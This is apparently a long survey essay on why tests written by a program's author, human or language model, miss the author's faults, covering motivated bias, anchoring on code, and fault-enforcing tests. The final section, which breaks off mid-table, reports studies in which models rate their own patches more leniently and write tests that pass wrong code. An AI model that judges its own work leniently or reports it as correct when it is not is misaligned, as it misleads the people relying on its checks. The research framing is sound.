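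The table assumes that any two wrong answers are the same. This is true of yes-or-no questions like those in the launch program, but two people can miscount a list of prices in different ways. The test would then fail, and somebody might investigate and find the fault. The table also leaves out slips. One of Knight and Leveson's students typed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, and the program failed 1,297 times as a result. A tester who works out the answer by hand, even the program's author, has no reason to repeat a typing mistake.

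### Do disinterested testers find the faults?

Knight and Leveson expected the people who construct test data to make the same errors as the programmers. They said this "makes some sense intuitively" and noted that nobody had shown that any kind of testing reduces shared faults. They cited one study of eight programs, by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

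Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) studied a situation closer to outside testing in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*. A self-check is code inside a program that looks for signs of an error while the program runs. Twenty-four programmers first designed checks from the specification of an aerospace program, then added checks to an existing version of it. Some programmers were much better at this than others, and many checks gave false alarms. Having no personal investment in the code was not enough to make someone a good judge of it.

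However, the checks exposed faults that a comparison of 28 versions on a million inputs had missed, apparently because the checks could examine intermediate values as well as final answers. Checks based on the specification alone were also less effective than a combination of specification-based and code-based checks. So although reading the code risks anchoring programmers, it can also help them think of places where the calculation might go wrong.

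Testers can also choose similar inputs. Stephen Edwards and Zalia Shams (2014) collected the tests that students wrote for an assignment in a data structures course and ran them against all the students' programs. According to a summary in *How do students test software units?* (2021), the tests covered an average of 95.4% of the branches in the code but detected only 13.6% of the bugs, and 90% of the tests were the same. Almost all the students had tested only the "happy path", the case in which nothing unusual happens.

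The grading probably made this worse. Students earned marks for branch coverage, so they had a reason to run every part of the code but little reason to look for unusual inputs. They might have found more bugs if their marks had depended on it. Even so, the similarity of their tests limits how much swapping programs could help. A student has no pride to protect in a classmate's program, but if nine in ten of the student's tests are ones the classmate has already run, the student will usually miss the same faults. Swapping also would not correct a misreading common to the class, but a teacher might catch it by checking each student's worked examples before coding began.

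## How can an observer tell which cause is at work?

Comparing authors with outsiders can't show which cause is at work, because the two groups differ in both what they want and what they know. An observer has to change one of these and keep everything else the same to find out which difference matters.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Change | Motivated bias | Shared misunderstanding | Anchoring on the code |
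|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the author's stake in the code passing | More tests trigger the fault | No change | No change |
| Have an outsider read the requirement and write the tests | More tests trigger the fault | More expected results are right | No change if the outsider also copies the output |
| State the requirement more clearly | Little change | More expected results are right | No change |
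| Hide the code and its output until the tester has written the expected results | Little change | No change | More expected results are right |

Suppose the shop adds a sentence to its request saying that a price of exactly 7 counts. The misreader discovers the mistake and corrects the expected result. The avoider already knew this, but the reminder might shame them into testing a 7. A programmer who pastes the program's output into the tests doesn't consult the request. The shop has to add the sentence after the programmers finish coding, because otherwise they would write different code and the observer would be comparing tests of different programs.

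It is hard to hide code from its authors because they remember what they wrote. The nearest equivalent to hiding it is Myers's rule of writing down every expected result before running the program.

### Signs in the tests

Often an observer can't run an experiment and has only the faulty program and its tests. The observer can still run the program and a reference solution on each test's input and compare the outputs. If the outputs always match, the tests lack the inputs that would expose the fault, as happens when an author avoids finding bugs. If the outputs differ on an input and the test still passes, the test's expected result is wrong, as happens when an author has misread the task.

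Tests that leave out some inputs are weak evidence that the author wanted the code to pass. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment who forgot one of the two angles had no reason to test it, and testers tend to favour inputs that confirm what they expect. A wrong expected result suggests that the author either misunderstood the request or anchored on the program's output. To tell which, an observer can ask the author to close the program and count by hand the prices in [5, 7, 9] that are at most 7. An author who misread the request will say 1, while one who understood it but copied the output will say 2.

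You can also watch what authors do with the results. An author with a stake may look for excuses when a test fails (a badly written test, an unrealistic input) but never check whether the passing tests should have passed. *Motivated Thinking*, by Molden and Higgins, describes this pattern in psychology experiments, where people spent longer on unwelcome evidence than on welcome evidence and thought of more reasons to doubt the unwelcome evidence. In one experiment, everyone "tested positive" for a made-up enzyme. People who believed the enzyme was harmful largely dismissed the test when they heard that it had a 10% false-positive rate, while those who believed it was beneficial thought the test highly valid however reliable it was.

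Extra scrutiny can find real mistakes. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes a study by Michael Mahoney in which experts reviewed versions of a manuscript with identical methods but different results. The manuscript contained an accidental typing error, and reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to notice it. An author who investigates a failing test may likewise be right that the test is wrong. But the wrong expected results that hide faults are in passing tests, which don't get the same scrutiny.

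An author who honestly believes that the code works would treat passes and failures differently even without wanting it to pass. According to *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008), people look for a cause when they fail unexpectedly, but not when they succeed as expected. Edwards and Smith (1996) treat it as widely accepted that people scrutinise arguments more if they conflict with what they already believe. MacCoun reports an experiment in which Jonathan Koehler gave people beliefs about two fictitious issues and then had them rate studies. They rated studies that agreed with those beliefs more favourably, though it is hard to see what personal stake they could have had.

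One way to separate the two causes is to vary the consequences of a failing test. Molden and Higgins describe a study in which women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than light drinkers by an article linking it to serious health problems in women. The difference disappeared when the article described only mild problems. An observer could tell some authors that a failing test means rewriting the whole module, and others that a colleague will fix the fault. If only the authors facing a rewrite make excuses, their expectations about the code can't easily explain the difference.

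### Four testers and 100 faulty programs

Suppose researchers collect 100 faulty programs with their authors' tests, then ask other people to test the same programs. They count a program as caught if at least one test detects a fault in it.

| Tester | Programs caught (invented) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 15 | |
| An outsider given the author's interpretation | 25 | 10 |
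| An outsider reading the requirement afresh | 45 | 20 |
| The person who set the requirement | 70 | 25 |

The gain of 20 is the easiest to interpret. Neither group of outsiders wrote the code or has a stake in it. If the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and gave both the same access to the code, the only systematic difference is whether they worked from the author's interpretation or from the requirement itself. Outsiders therefore missed the faults in about 20 programs because they worked from the author's interpretation. Some of these faults may be omissions rather than misreadings, since an author who forgot a special case would leave it out of the summary. Misunderstanding could also account for more than 20, because some outsiders will have misread the requirement in the same way as the author.

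The effect of motivated bias could be smaller or larger than the gain of 10, because the author and the outsider worked from the same interpretation but the outsider also didn't write the code. The effect would be smaller if authors test their own code worse even when they don't care whether it passes, which could happen because they have spent days convincing themselves that it works, may be tired of it, and know what it outputs. It would be larger if the outsider missed faults that a disinterested author would find, since authors know which parts they rushed.

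To measure motivated bias, researchers need some authors who have no stake in whether their program is accepted. Suppose a coin toss decides which authors get paid if their program is accepted. Suppose also that authors who could be paid catch 15 faulty programs per 100, authors who couldn't catch 18, and outsiders catch 25. The money then accounts for 3 of the 10 programs separating the first group from outsiders. The other 7 come from everything else that distinguishes authors from outsiders, including any pride authors still have in their code.

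The order of the rows also matters. Removing the stake helps little when the expected results are wrong, so its effect looks small among people who share the author's misreading. Suppose that authors always catch 60% as many programs as outsiders with the same information (15 is 60% of 25). Authors with the fresh reader's understanding of the requirement would then catch 27 programs to the outsider's 45, a gap of 18 instead of 10. The researchers could check this by giving some authors the fresh reader's notes before they write their tests.

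The person who set the requirement knows what it was supposed to mean, which probably explains much of the gain of 25. But this person may also know the business better, and wants to find faults before paying for the program. In the card experiments, people tested a claim better when they wanted it to be false, so some of the 25 could come from motivation rather than better knowledge. The 30 programs that even this person fails to catch may have faults that appear only on inputs nobody thinks to try.

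The researchers also need to know which outputs are right. MacCoun points out that a disagreement between two judges doesn't show which of them is biased, and both could be wrong. If another reader of the requirement writes a reference solution, that reader could misread the requirement the same way the author did. The person who set the requirement should therefore check the reference solution, at least on the inputs where the testers disagree.

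A sample of 100 is also rather small. If we treat the groups as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 10 runs from about −1 to 21. Comparing the testers program by program would usually narrow the interval.

### Can each explanation fit any result?

Psychologists spent years on a similar problem. People tend to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on luck or other people. The motivational explanation is that this protects their self-esteem. The cognitive explanation is that people usually expect to succeed, so a failure seems to have an unusual cause.

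The critics of the 1970s had explained the evidence for motivated bias without appealing to motives. In 1982, as Kunda recounts, Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that the usual experiments couldn't settle whether motives were at work, because each side could stretch its explanation to fit the other's evidence.

People who expect to do badly become less self-serving and sometimes even blame themselves for failure, which seems to favour the cognitive explanation. But Shepperd and colleagues note that these expectations may come from a motivated process. People also sometimes claim less credit in public than in private, which could be evidence against a self-serving motive or could reflect a wish to seem modest.

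An observer determined to find a motive can also find one in any author's tests. An author who never tries a list with a 7 may be avoiding bad news, or may be sure that the boundary is right. Another who tests the boundary thoroughly may have no bias, or may want to look careful.

Kruglanski (2001), in *Motivation and Social Cognition*, reports that Tetlock and Levi wanted to tell the causes apart by finding effects that only a motive would produce, such as physical arousal or distress when people meet unwelcome information. Kruglanski thinks researchers have since found them. In one experiment, which Molden and Higgins describe, people took an intelligence test and then rode an exercise bike before hearing how they had done. Those who heard one minute after the ride knew that the exercise had worked them up, and those who heard after nine minutes had calmed down. Those who heard after five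 minutes were still worked up but no longer connected this with the bike, so they attributed the feeling to their result. They were much more likely than the others to credit their ability for success and blame bad luck for failure. This is hard to explain in purely cognitive terms, since a few minutes' delay shouldn't change how well people expected to do.

Many psychologists have stopped treating motivational and cognitive explanations as rivals. Molden and Higgins call the result of Tetlock and Levi's paper an "uneasy armistice", and Shepperd and colleagues consider the choice between motivation and cognition a false one. That may be right for people's explanations of success, but the distinction matters in practice for testing, because a clearer requirement does little to help an author who is avoiding bad news.

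### Separating wishes from ordinary updating

Political scientists have revived the problem in a more mathematical form. The usual standard for rational belief is Bayes' rule, which for two pieces of evidence that are independent given the truth says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio₁ × likelihood ratio₂

A likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the belief is true, divided by how probable it is if the belief is false. Suppose two programmers are each 90% sure that their code is right (odds of 9 to 1), one because their last few programs worked and the other because they want to go home. A test then fails. Both think such a failure is three times as likely if the code is wrong as if it is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3 and their odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. They respond identically, so an observer can't tell from the response that one started with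 wishful thinking.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, build on an earlier paper by Andrew Little to get around this. They use the fact that multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so a rational person who ends up with the same information should reach the same belief whichever piece came first. But people who filter evidence to suit a wish can do so only once they know what they want to believe.

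In one experiment, 1,500 Americans judged ballot proposals after seeing a reason for or against each one and the names of some politicians who supported or opposed it. Endorsements from a participant's own party raised support by about 12 percentage points compared with endorsements from the other party. The effect was no larger when participants saw the endorsements before the reason, so what looks like bias may have been trust in their party's judgement.

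The second experiment was closer to the mock lawsuits. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among participants who learned their side after reading the information, those assigned to argue for the proposal ended up 7.1 points more favourable to it than those assigned to argue against it. The gap was 4.7 points larger among participants who learned their side first. The assigned side is not evidence of whether a proposal is good, so ordinary updating doesn't explain why learning it earlier should have a larger effect.

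It is less clear how the extra effect arose. About half of it built up while people were reading, which suggests that they gave more weight to information that helped their side. But Little and Nunnari thought of this analysis only after the experiment. They found no significant difference in what people remembered.

Another approach is to compare how people respond to real and hypothetical facts. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, told some people a fact and asked what they now believed, and asked others what they would believe if it were true. Little and Nunnari report that the real fact changed people's views less than the hypothetical one did, especially if it was unwelcome. An experimenter could ask half of a group of programmers, before a test is run, whether a failure would mean that the code is wrong, and ask the other half the same question after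 showing them an actual failure. If those shown a real failure are more inclined to blame the test, that suggests they are resisting the result.

None of this work covers how people seek information, and the avoider goes wrong by seeking it selectively. Little and Nunnari deliberately gave everyone the same amount of information, and they acknowledge that selective searching could bias beliefs even if people process what they find perfectly.

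Little and Nunnari admit that a motive affecting only people's initial beliefs is nearly impossible to detect, but they consider it less harmful in the long run because enough evidence will bring people with different motives into agreement. This is less reassuring when authors test their own code, because an author who is too confident can stop testing before that evidence arrives.

### What random assignment settles

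Tetlock and Levi's argument is strongest when an observer compares people who already differ in what they want, because such people usually also differ in what they know. It is much weaker when the stake is assigned at random, because the groups then don't differ, on average, in anything else. An observer could detect even a wish that affects only initial beliefs, because the people with a stake would be more confident before any testing.

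Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that an experiment has to manipulate the desire itself, but thinks nobody has yet done this cleanly for political loyalties. This is easier with programmers, because researchers can assign payments more readily than party membership. But if programmers learn about the payment before they start, they may read the requirement more closely or write better code, so what they know changes along with what they want. To isolate the effect on testing, researchers should randomly assign the payments after the code is finished. They should also pay a third group for finding faults. Otherwise they might compare people who want the code to pass with people who want it to fail, and not know which group differs from people who don't care.

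Random assignment can show that a stake makes tests worse, but part of the old dispute remains open because it can't show whether people avoided certain inputs, lost interest sooner, or became more confident and saw no need to continue. Even if payment made no difference, pride might still matter. And a manager can't use the average result of an experiment to determine why one programmer left out the 7.

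### When a wish chooses the reading

Sometimes the two causes work together. Suppose the shop had asked for prices "up to 7", which only some people take to include 7. A programmer has finished the function with `p < 7` and would have to stay late to change it. The programmer reflects that "up to 7" could mean "below 7", and after a while that seems to be what the shop obviously meant. The programmer then writes a test that expects 1 for [3, 7, 12].

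A programmer whose wishes led them to misread a requirement sincerely believes their reading and writes the same test as someone who simply misunderstood it. If Kunda is right that people need a justification for believing what they want, an unclear requirement provides one. Molden and Higgins describe a related habit, in which people adjust what counts as success to suit themselves. For example, goal-oriented people think that determination makes a good leader, while people-oriented ones prefer dependability.

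In *Relocating Motivational Effects*, Anderson and Slusher (1986) found something similar in experiments on success and failure. Making people care about the outcome changed which beliefs about themselves seemed relevant. Those beliefs then led to the usual self-serving explanations, even among observers with nothing at stake. Anderson and Slusher concluded that motivation affects how people frame a problem, not how they choose an answer afterwards.

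If programmers work the same way, an outsider who receives the author's interpretation will be influenced by the author's wish without sharing it. In the invented example, some of the gain of 20 could then be due to motivated bias after all. Tossing the coin after coding could also fail to reveal this bias, because the programmer may already have settled on an interpretation.

To detect a motivated misreading, researchers can make different readings convenient for different people. They would give everyone the phrase "up to 7" and a finished program, choosing at random whether the program includes 7. They would also choose at random who gets paid if the program is accepted. Everyone then writes down what the program should return for [3, 7, 12]. Some people with no stake will give the answer that matches their program, perhaps because the code influenced them. But if, say, 75% of the people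 with a stake do so, compared with 55% of the others, the stake accounts for the extra 20 points.

The researchers would then repeat the experiment with "up to and including 7". A misreading that relies on ambiguous wording as an excuse should largely disappear, and the two groups should give similar answers. A clearer requirement can therefore prevent this kind of motivated bias, as long as programmers see it before they have code to defend.

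## Do a language model's tests repeat the errors in its code?

Unlike a human author, a language model has only its training and the text of the current session to go on. If it writes tests in a fresh context, meaning a new session that contains only the requirement, it can't take expected results from the code. It may still misread the requirement in the same way, because its training hasn't changed.

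### Same session or fresh context

Konstantinou and colleagues compared the two with five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in three standard collections of Python problems. The researchers kept only programs that ran but gave wrong answers and failed no more than half of the reference tests. For each task they then picked the program that failed the fewest tests, to make the remaining faults hard to find.

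In the same-session condition, the user asks for a program, the model's reply is the faulty program, and the user then asks for tests. The researchers inserted the reply so every condition tested the same program. In the fresh context, the model is given only the task description. The 14% and 25% detection rates given earlier come from this comparison. All five models did worse in the same session, by 7.9 percentage points (Llama 3.3) to 17.7 (GPT-4.1-mini).

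The researchers also varied what the model saw in new sessions. Adding the faulty code to the task description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered it by another 1.9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant for any model. The description therefore barely helped the models once they could see the code, as we would expect if they were anchoring on the code rather than misreading the requirement.

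Whether the model appears to have written the code also seems to matter little. Faulty code pasted into a new session harmed the tests about as much as the same code presented as the model's own earlier reply. If the models were biased toward their own code, the tests should have been clearly worse in the second case. This evidence covers only the tests that models write, and a model could still be lenient when it judges its own output.

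Prompting the models to reason more didn't help. Konstantinou and colleagues tried three common techniques with the code in view: summarising the code first, reasoning step by step before writing tests (chain-of-thought), and answering checking questions about a first draft of the tests (chain-of-verification). Detection was still 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone. With the checking questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but caught fewer faults. This is probably because the model still had the faulty code in view when it checked its tests, and a wrong expected result would match that code.

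Tests written from a description did better even when the description was poor. For one of the three collections, the researchers used descriptions that others had deliberately weakened, for example by making the wording vague. Tests written from these still beat tests written with the code in view by 10.6 to 14.0 points.

### Wrong expected results or missing inputs?

The triggering rates suggest that seeing the code harms the expected results in a model's tests more than it harms the choice of inputs. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults of any condition, while detecting the most. If seeing the code led models to avoid its weak spots, the tests written with the code in view would trigger fewer faults than those written without it.

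To see how this can happen, suppose that tests written with the code in view trigger 60 of every 100 faults, and tests written from the description alone trigger 50. These triggering rates are invented, but the detection rates, 14% and 25%, are measured. The expected-result factor is then 14/60, or 23%, for tests written with the code in view and 25/50, or 50%, for description-only tests. In this example, the description-only tests trigger fewer faults, but when they trigger one, they expect the correct result about twice as often.

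Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the results well. The description-only tests weren't the most numerous, and they ran about the same share of the code's lines as the other tests (over 95% for every model). Konstantinou and colleagues didn't inspect the expected results, so the conclusion is an inference from the gap between triggering a fault and detecting it. The gap also doesn't show that models copied wrong answers from the code, since a test leaves the fault undetected if its expected result matches neither the correct program nor the faulty one.

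In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to repair programs whose behavior had changed under a new version of Python, Node.js or SQLite. Each model first wrote test inputs, and the expected results came from running the old program on the old version. The models therefore couldn't get the expected results wrong, which helps to isolate the effect of their choice of inputs. A model's own tests were no worse at blocking its wrong repairs than tests from other models. This gives no evidence that a model is especially likely to miss the inputs that break its own code, though the comparison covers only 21 tasks and the models chose their inputs before they wrote any code.

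Good inputs were still valuable. A check on typical inputs let through 41% of the possible wrong repairs, and adding a single input based on the release notes cut this to 6.5%.

### Tests that enforce a bug

Researchers need to compare wrong expected results with what the faulty program does to see whether they come from the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, using 318 methods (functions that belong to a class) from real bugs in open-source Java projects. They gave 11 models either the faulty method or the developers' later fix, along with parts of the surrounding class, and asked for tests. Then they ran every test on both versions.

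They call a test misguided, another name for fault-enforcing, if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the fixed one. An effective test does the opposite. For example, one method should treat two pieces of text as equal if their contents match, even if Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returned false when it compared "abc" stored as two different types, and a model given this version wrote a test asserting that false was correct.

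When the models were given faulty code, 3.84% of their tests were misguided, compared with 0.46% when they were given the fixed code. Effective tests rose from 2.98% with the faulty code to 8.51% with the fixed code.

These percentages are small because most tests don't exercise the bug. More than 90% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed code. The tests that passed on one version and failed on the other are more revealing: 57% of them enforced the bug when the model had seen the faulty code, compared with 5% when it had seen the fixed code.

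Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, produced more misguided tests from faulty code than other models did (4.61% against 2.94%), and slightly more effective tests from fixed code. Across all the models, those that wrote a higher proportion of misguided tests from faulty code also tended to write a higher proportion of effective tests from fixed code (r = 0.72). A plausible reason is that models that understand code well can predict exactly what it returns, so their tests expect wrong results when the code is wrong. If so, we shouldn't expect more capable models to avoid the problem as long as they treat the code as a guide to what it should do.

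Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability that three models assigned to the tests, using models whose internal probabilities were available. Each model scored only tests written by other developers' models. Misguided tests were more probable when the prompt contained the faulty code, and effective tests were more probable when it contained the fixed code. For one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) of a misguided test was −1.21 with the faulty code and −1.31 with the fixed code, so each token was on average about 10% more probable with the faulty code.

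People wrote these bugs, so the models had no code of their own to defend. The models also had no separate statement of the requirement. A programmer given only an unfamiliar method would probably treat its code as the best evidence of what it should do, and would sometimes write the same tests. The findings therefore show how strongly code influences a test's expected results. Konstantinou and colleagues found that this influence persists even when the prompt states the requirement.

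A developer is unlikely to notice any of this from a coverage report. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used the same 318 methods in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* and found that coverage can be informative when the model is given correct code. When the code may already contain the bug, coverage doesn't reliably show whether the tests will find it.

### Replacing the code with a description

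If no written requirement exists, a model in a fresh context has only the code to base its tests on. Zhao and colleagues address this by first having the model read the code and write a short description of what the method is meant to do, without quoting the code. They then prompt the model for tests, giving it the description but not the body of the method.

The table gives the average number of tests per model. The last column gives misguided tests as a share of misguided and effective tests combined.

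| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided | Effective | Misguided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 | 104 | 57% |
| Description written from the faulty code | 113 | 187 | 38% |
| Both | 146 | 122 | 55% |
| Neither | 64 | 95 | 40% |

Replacing the code in the prompt with the description raised the number of effective tests by about 80%. When the prompt included both, most of that gain disappeared, and there were slightly more misguided tests than with the code alone. This matches the result on the Python problems, where models barely used a description if they were also given the code.

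In a stronger version of the method, the model first looks for logical mistakes and missing safety checks, then describes how a correct version of the code would behave. This did better, producing 230 effective tests and 87 misguided ones. On average, tests exposed the bug in 87 of the 318 methods, compared with 45 when the models worked directly from the code. When the models did the same analysis but still had the code, they wrote 174 misguided tests, more than with no analysis. So telling a model that the code may be wrong works less well than removing the code.

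The analysis made a difference for one method, which builds a web page tooltip but doesn't escape the text, meaning that it doesn't convert characters with a special meaning in HTML. In the basic description, the model wrote that the text "should be properly escaped", which presented the bug as a rule for callers to follow. That description led to three misguided tests and no effective ones. The stronger prompt produced a description in which the method does the escaping, and this led to five effective tests and no misguided ones.

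Some bugs remain when a model describes the code in words. Two people read all 636 descriptions that two of the models had written with the stronger prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15% of the descriptions preserved the bug and 62% stated the correct behaviour. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 21% and 47%. The rest did neither. Gemini's bug-preserving descriptions covered 48 methods, but these made up more than half of the methods for which it wrote any misguided tests. When writing those tests, the model was like an outside tester who hasn't seen the code but has been given the author's mistaken interpretation of it.

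The remedy takes only one extra request to the model. With the stronger prompt, the share of tests that fail on both versions, because they check for behaviour that neither has, rose from about 16% to 18%. A requirement written down before the code existed, if there is one, is a better basis for tests than a description reconstructed from faulty code.

The bottom row of the table suggests that anchoring doesn't explain every misguided test. In that condition, the models saw only the faulty method's name, its parameters and parts of the surrounding class, not the method itself or a description of it. They wrote fewer misguided tests, but 40% of the tests that could tell the versions apart still enforced the bug. Some of these may be guesses, since only 57% of all the tests in this condition passed on either version. Neighbouring code may also have hinted at the faulty behaviour. In other cases,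 the model may have made the programmer's mistake independently, just as Knight and Leveson's students independently made the same mistakes as each other.

### Do the tests change the finished code?

Models usually write tests as part of a longer job. A coding agent is a model that can edit files and run commands repeatedly until it marks the job as finished. If its tests mostly agree with its code, writing more of them shouldn't help much.

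*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 runs in which agents tried to fix real issues in Python projects. Six models worked on the same 500 issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because these models differ in many other ways, the researchers also changed the instructions, asking two models to write tests and two others not to.

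| Model | Instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. When told to add test files, GPT-5.2 did so on 93% of the issues. It solved 27 issues it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved before.

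This is only weak evidence that the agents' tests repeat their errors. The agents could still run the projects' existing human-written tests, which may have done most of the useful checking. Many of the new test files also contained few real checks. For the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 statements that print a value and 5 that compare a result with an expectation. When a test only prints a value, the model has to decide afterwards whether it looks right, a habit Myers warned against.

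The experiment also can't rule out a modest benefit from testing. Both models that stopped writing tests solved fewer issues, and for Kimi the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Chen and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the conditions are equally effective. Each condition had only one run per issue, and some of the original runs used a different version of the agent software.

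*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, measures more directly how well an agent's own tests predict whether its code will pass hidden tests. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. The difficulty of the tasks could explain that figure, but the benchmark also allows a comparison between attempts at the same stage. In stages where some attempts ended with the agent's tests passing and others with them failing, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed, so the agent's tests were a weak predictor of the hidden test results.

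In stages where the agents' tests covered every stated criterion, the code still failed the hidden tests 45% of the time, so missing tests for those criteria can't explain all the failures. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of stages that ended with passing self-tests also passed the hidden tests. The agents in these stages were building on faulty code and may have assumed it was correct, though difficult features probably also cause failures in consecutive stages.

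### What a fresh context leaves behind

A fresh context removes anchoring, but tests written in one still missed about 75% of the faults in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment. That figure would probably be lower for ordinary bugs, because the researchers had picked the hardest fault for each task. The tests must have failed to trigger some of the missed faults. In other cases, a test triggered the fault but had the wrong expected result, even though the model had never seen the code.

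*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating these explanations. The researchers collected about 6,000 hard faults from programs that five models had written. Sets of tests that covered as much of the code as possible triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults but detected only 1–2%. The researchers then hid the code, gave the models inputs already known to trigger the faults, and asked them to work out the expected results from the task description. This improved detection by only about 6.6% on average. Neither anchoring on the code nor a poor choice of inputs can explain the faults the models still missed.

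Random miscalculations are unlikely to explain the missed faults, although a model that understands the requirement perfectly may still work out the wrong answer for an awkward input. Hamidi and colleagues count a fault as detected whenever the faulty program's output differs from the expected result on a triggering input. A random miscalculation would usually differ from the faulty output too, and so would count as a success. The misses must therefore come from expected results that match the faulty output, or from checks too loose to detect the difference, such as "returns a number". Shared misunderstanding would produce matching errors, but they can also arise when a model makes the same slip twice on a hard case.

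Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, found a similar pattern in programming contest problems. They compared how often models' programs passed the official tests with how often they passed tests made by the same models. When a model chose the inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the pass rate was up to 5 percentage points higher than on the official tests. When the model supplied the outputs too, the pass rate was up to 40 points higher. A program fails a test if its output differs from the expected one, so wrong expected outputs raise the pass rate only when the program produces the same wrong outputs.

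Some of the 40 points may arise because a model that has to work out each answer itself chooses small, easy inputs, which its program is more likely to handle. The models' own tests also caught some of their errors. But Zhang and colleagues report another sign that a model's mistakes are correlated. They recorded which official tests each wrong program failed, and found that programs from the same model failed in especially similar ways, while people's wrong programs failed in much more varied ways. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the same inputs are hard each time the model writes a program, so we might expect them to be hard when it writes the tests too.

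*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. Four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. The researchers ran each suite on a correct program written by a person and, if the model had produced a wrong program for the same request, on that program too.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
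| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

If a test suite passed or failed programs at random, the rate at which it accepted the correct program and the rate at which it rejected wrong ones would add up to 100%. For GLM-5.2, they add up to 126%, so its suites gave some information about whether a program was correct. For Fable 5, they add up to only 69%. Its suites rejected the correct program 44% of the time and the wrong ones 13% of the time, so a failure was, if anything, a sign that the program was correct.

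This is hard to explain unless the tests and the wrong programs had something in common, but that need not have been a shared misreading. If the specification doesn't give the name of a function or the format of its output, a model may make the same arbitrary choice in its tests and its code, and a correct program with a different name or format would fail. The comparison is also rough, because Fable 5 had produced wrong programs in only seven projects, and the 95% confidence interval for its 13% runs from 1% to 29%.

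Misreadings are only one of several problems in tests written this way. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests that models had written. The most common fault, found in 28 of them, was expecting behaviour nobody had requested. Another 19 called the wrong function or used a function incorrectly, and 15 misunderstood the logic in the description.

None of these studies shows how many of the faults in the missing 75% come from a shared misreading and how many from hard inputs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether separate contexts are enough to make tests independent or a different model must write them, since two sessions with one model share its training.

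Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving the model the requirement and an input known to trigger the fault, such as [3, 7, 12] in the price example, and asking for the expected result in 100 fresh contexts. If the model has trouble counting, its wrong answers should vary, but if it takes "at most 7" to mean "below 7", it should keep answering 1. The researchers could then add to the prompt that a price of exactly 7 counts. If the answers change to 2, the model could already do the task and had misread the request.

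## Do models act as if they wanted their code to pass?

Misreadings, hard inputs and anchoring can all spoil a model's tests even if nothing in the model favours one result over another. We can call a model's behaviour motivated if it changes with its stake in the result while the information stays the same. This definition lets us check whether something like motivated bias also affects the tests without settling whether a language model can want anything.

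Suppose researchers give a model the shop's request and the faulty price function, and ask for tests. In half of the sessions, they tell the model that it must rewrite the function if a test fails. In the other half, they tell it that a colleague will fix any fault. If the model leaves out the 7 more often when it faces a rewrite, the behaviour is motivated. If it leaves out the 7 equally often in both halves, the tests are still bad, but avoiding a rewrite isn't the reason.

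Such prompts need careful wording, because a statement about the stake can also give the model information about the code. For example, offering a reward for every fault found suggests that the code has faults.

### Models rating their own patches

Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment covered the tests that models write, not how models judge their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix real issues in open-source projects and then rate how correct each fix, or patch, was. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many patches would be wrong, and used the projects' own tests to decide which were right.

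The model gave its rating in the same reply as the patch, in its next reply, or in a fresh context where the user presented the patch without saying who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1, and random ratings score 0.5 on average.

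| When the model rated its patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| In a fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| In its next reply | 0.92 | 8 |
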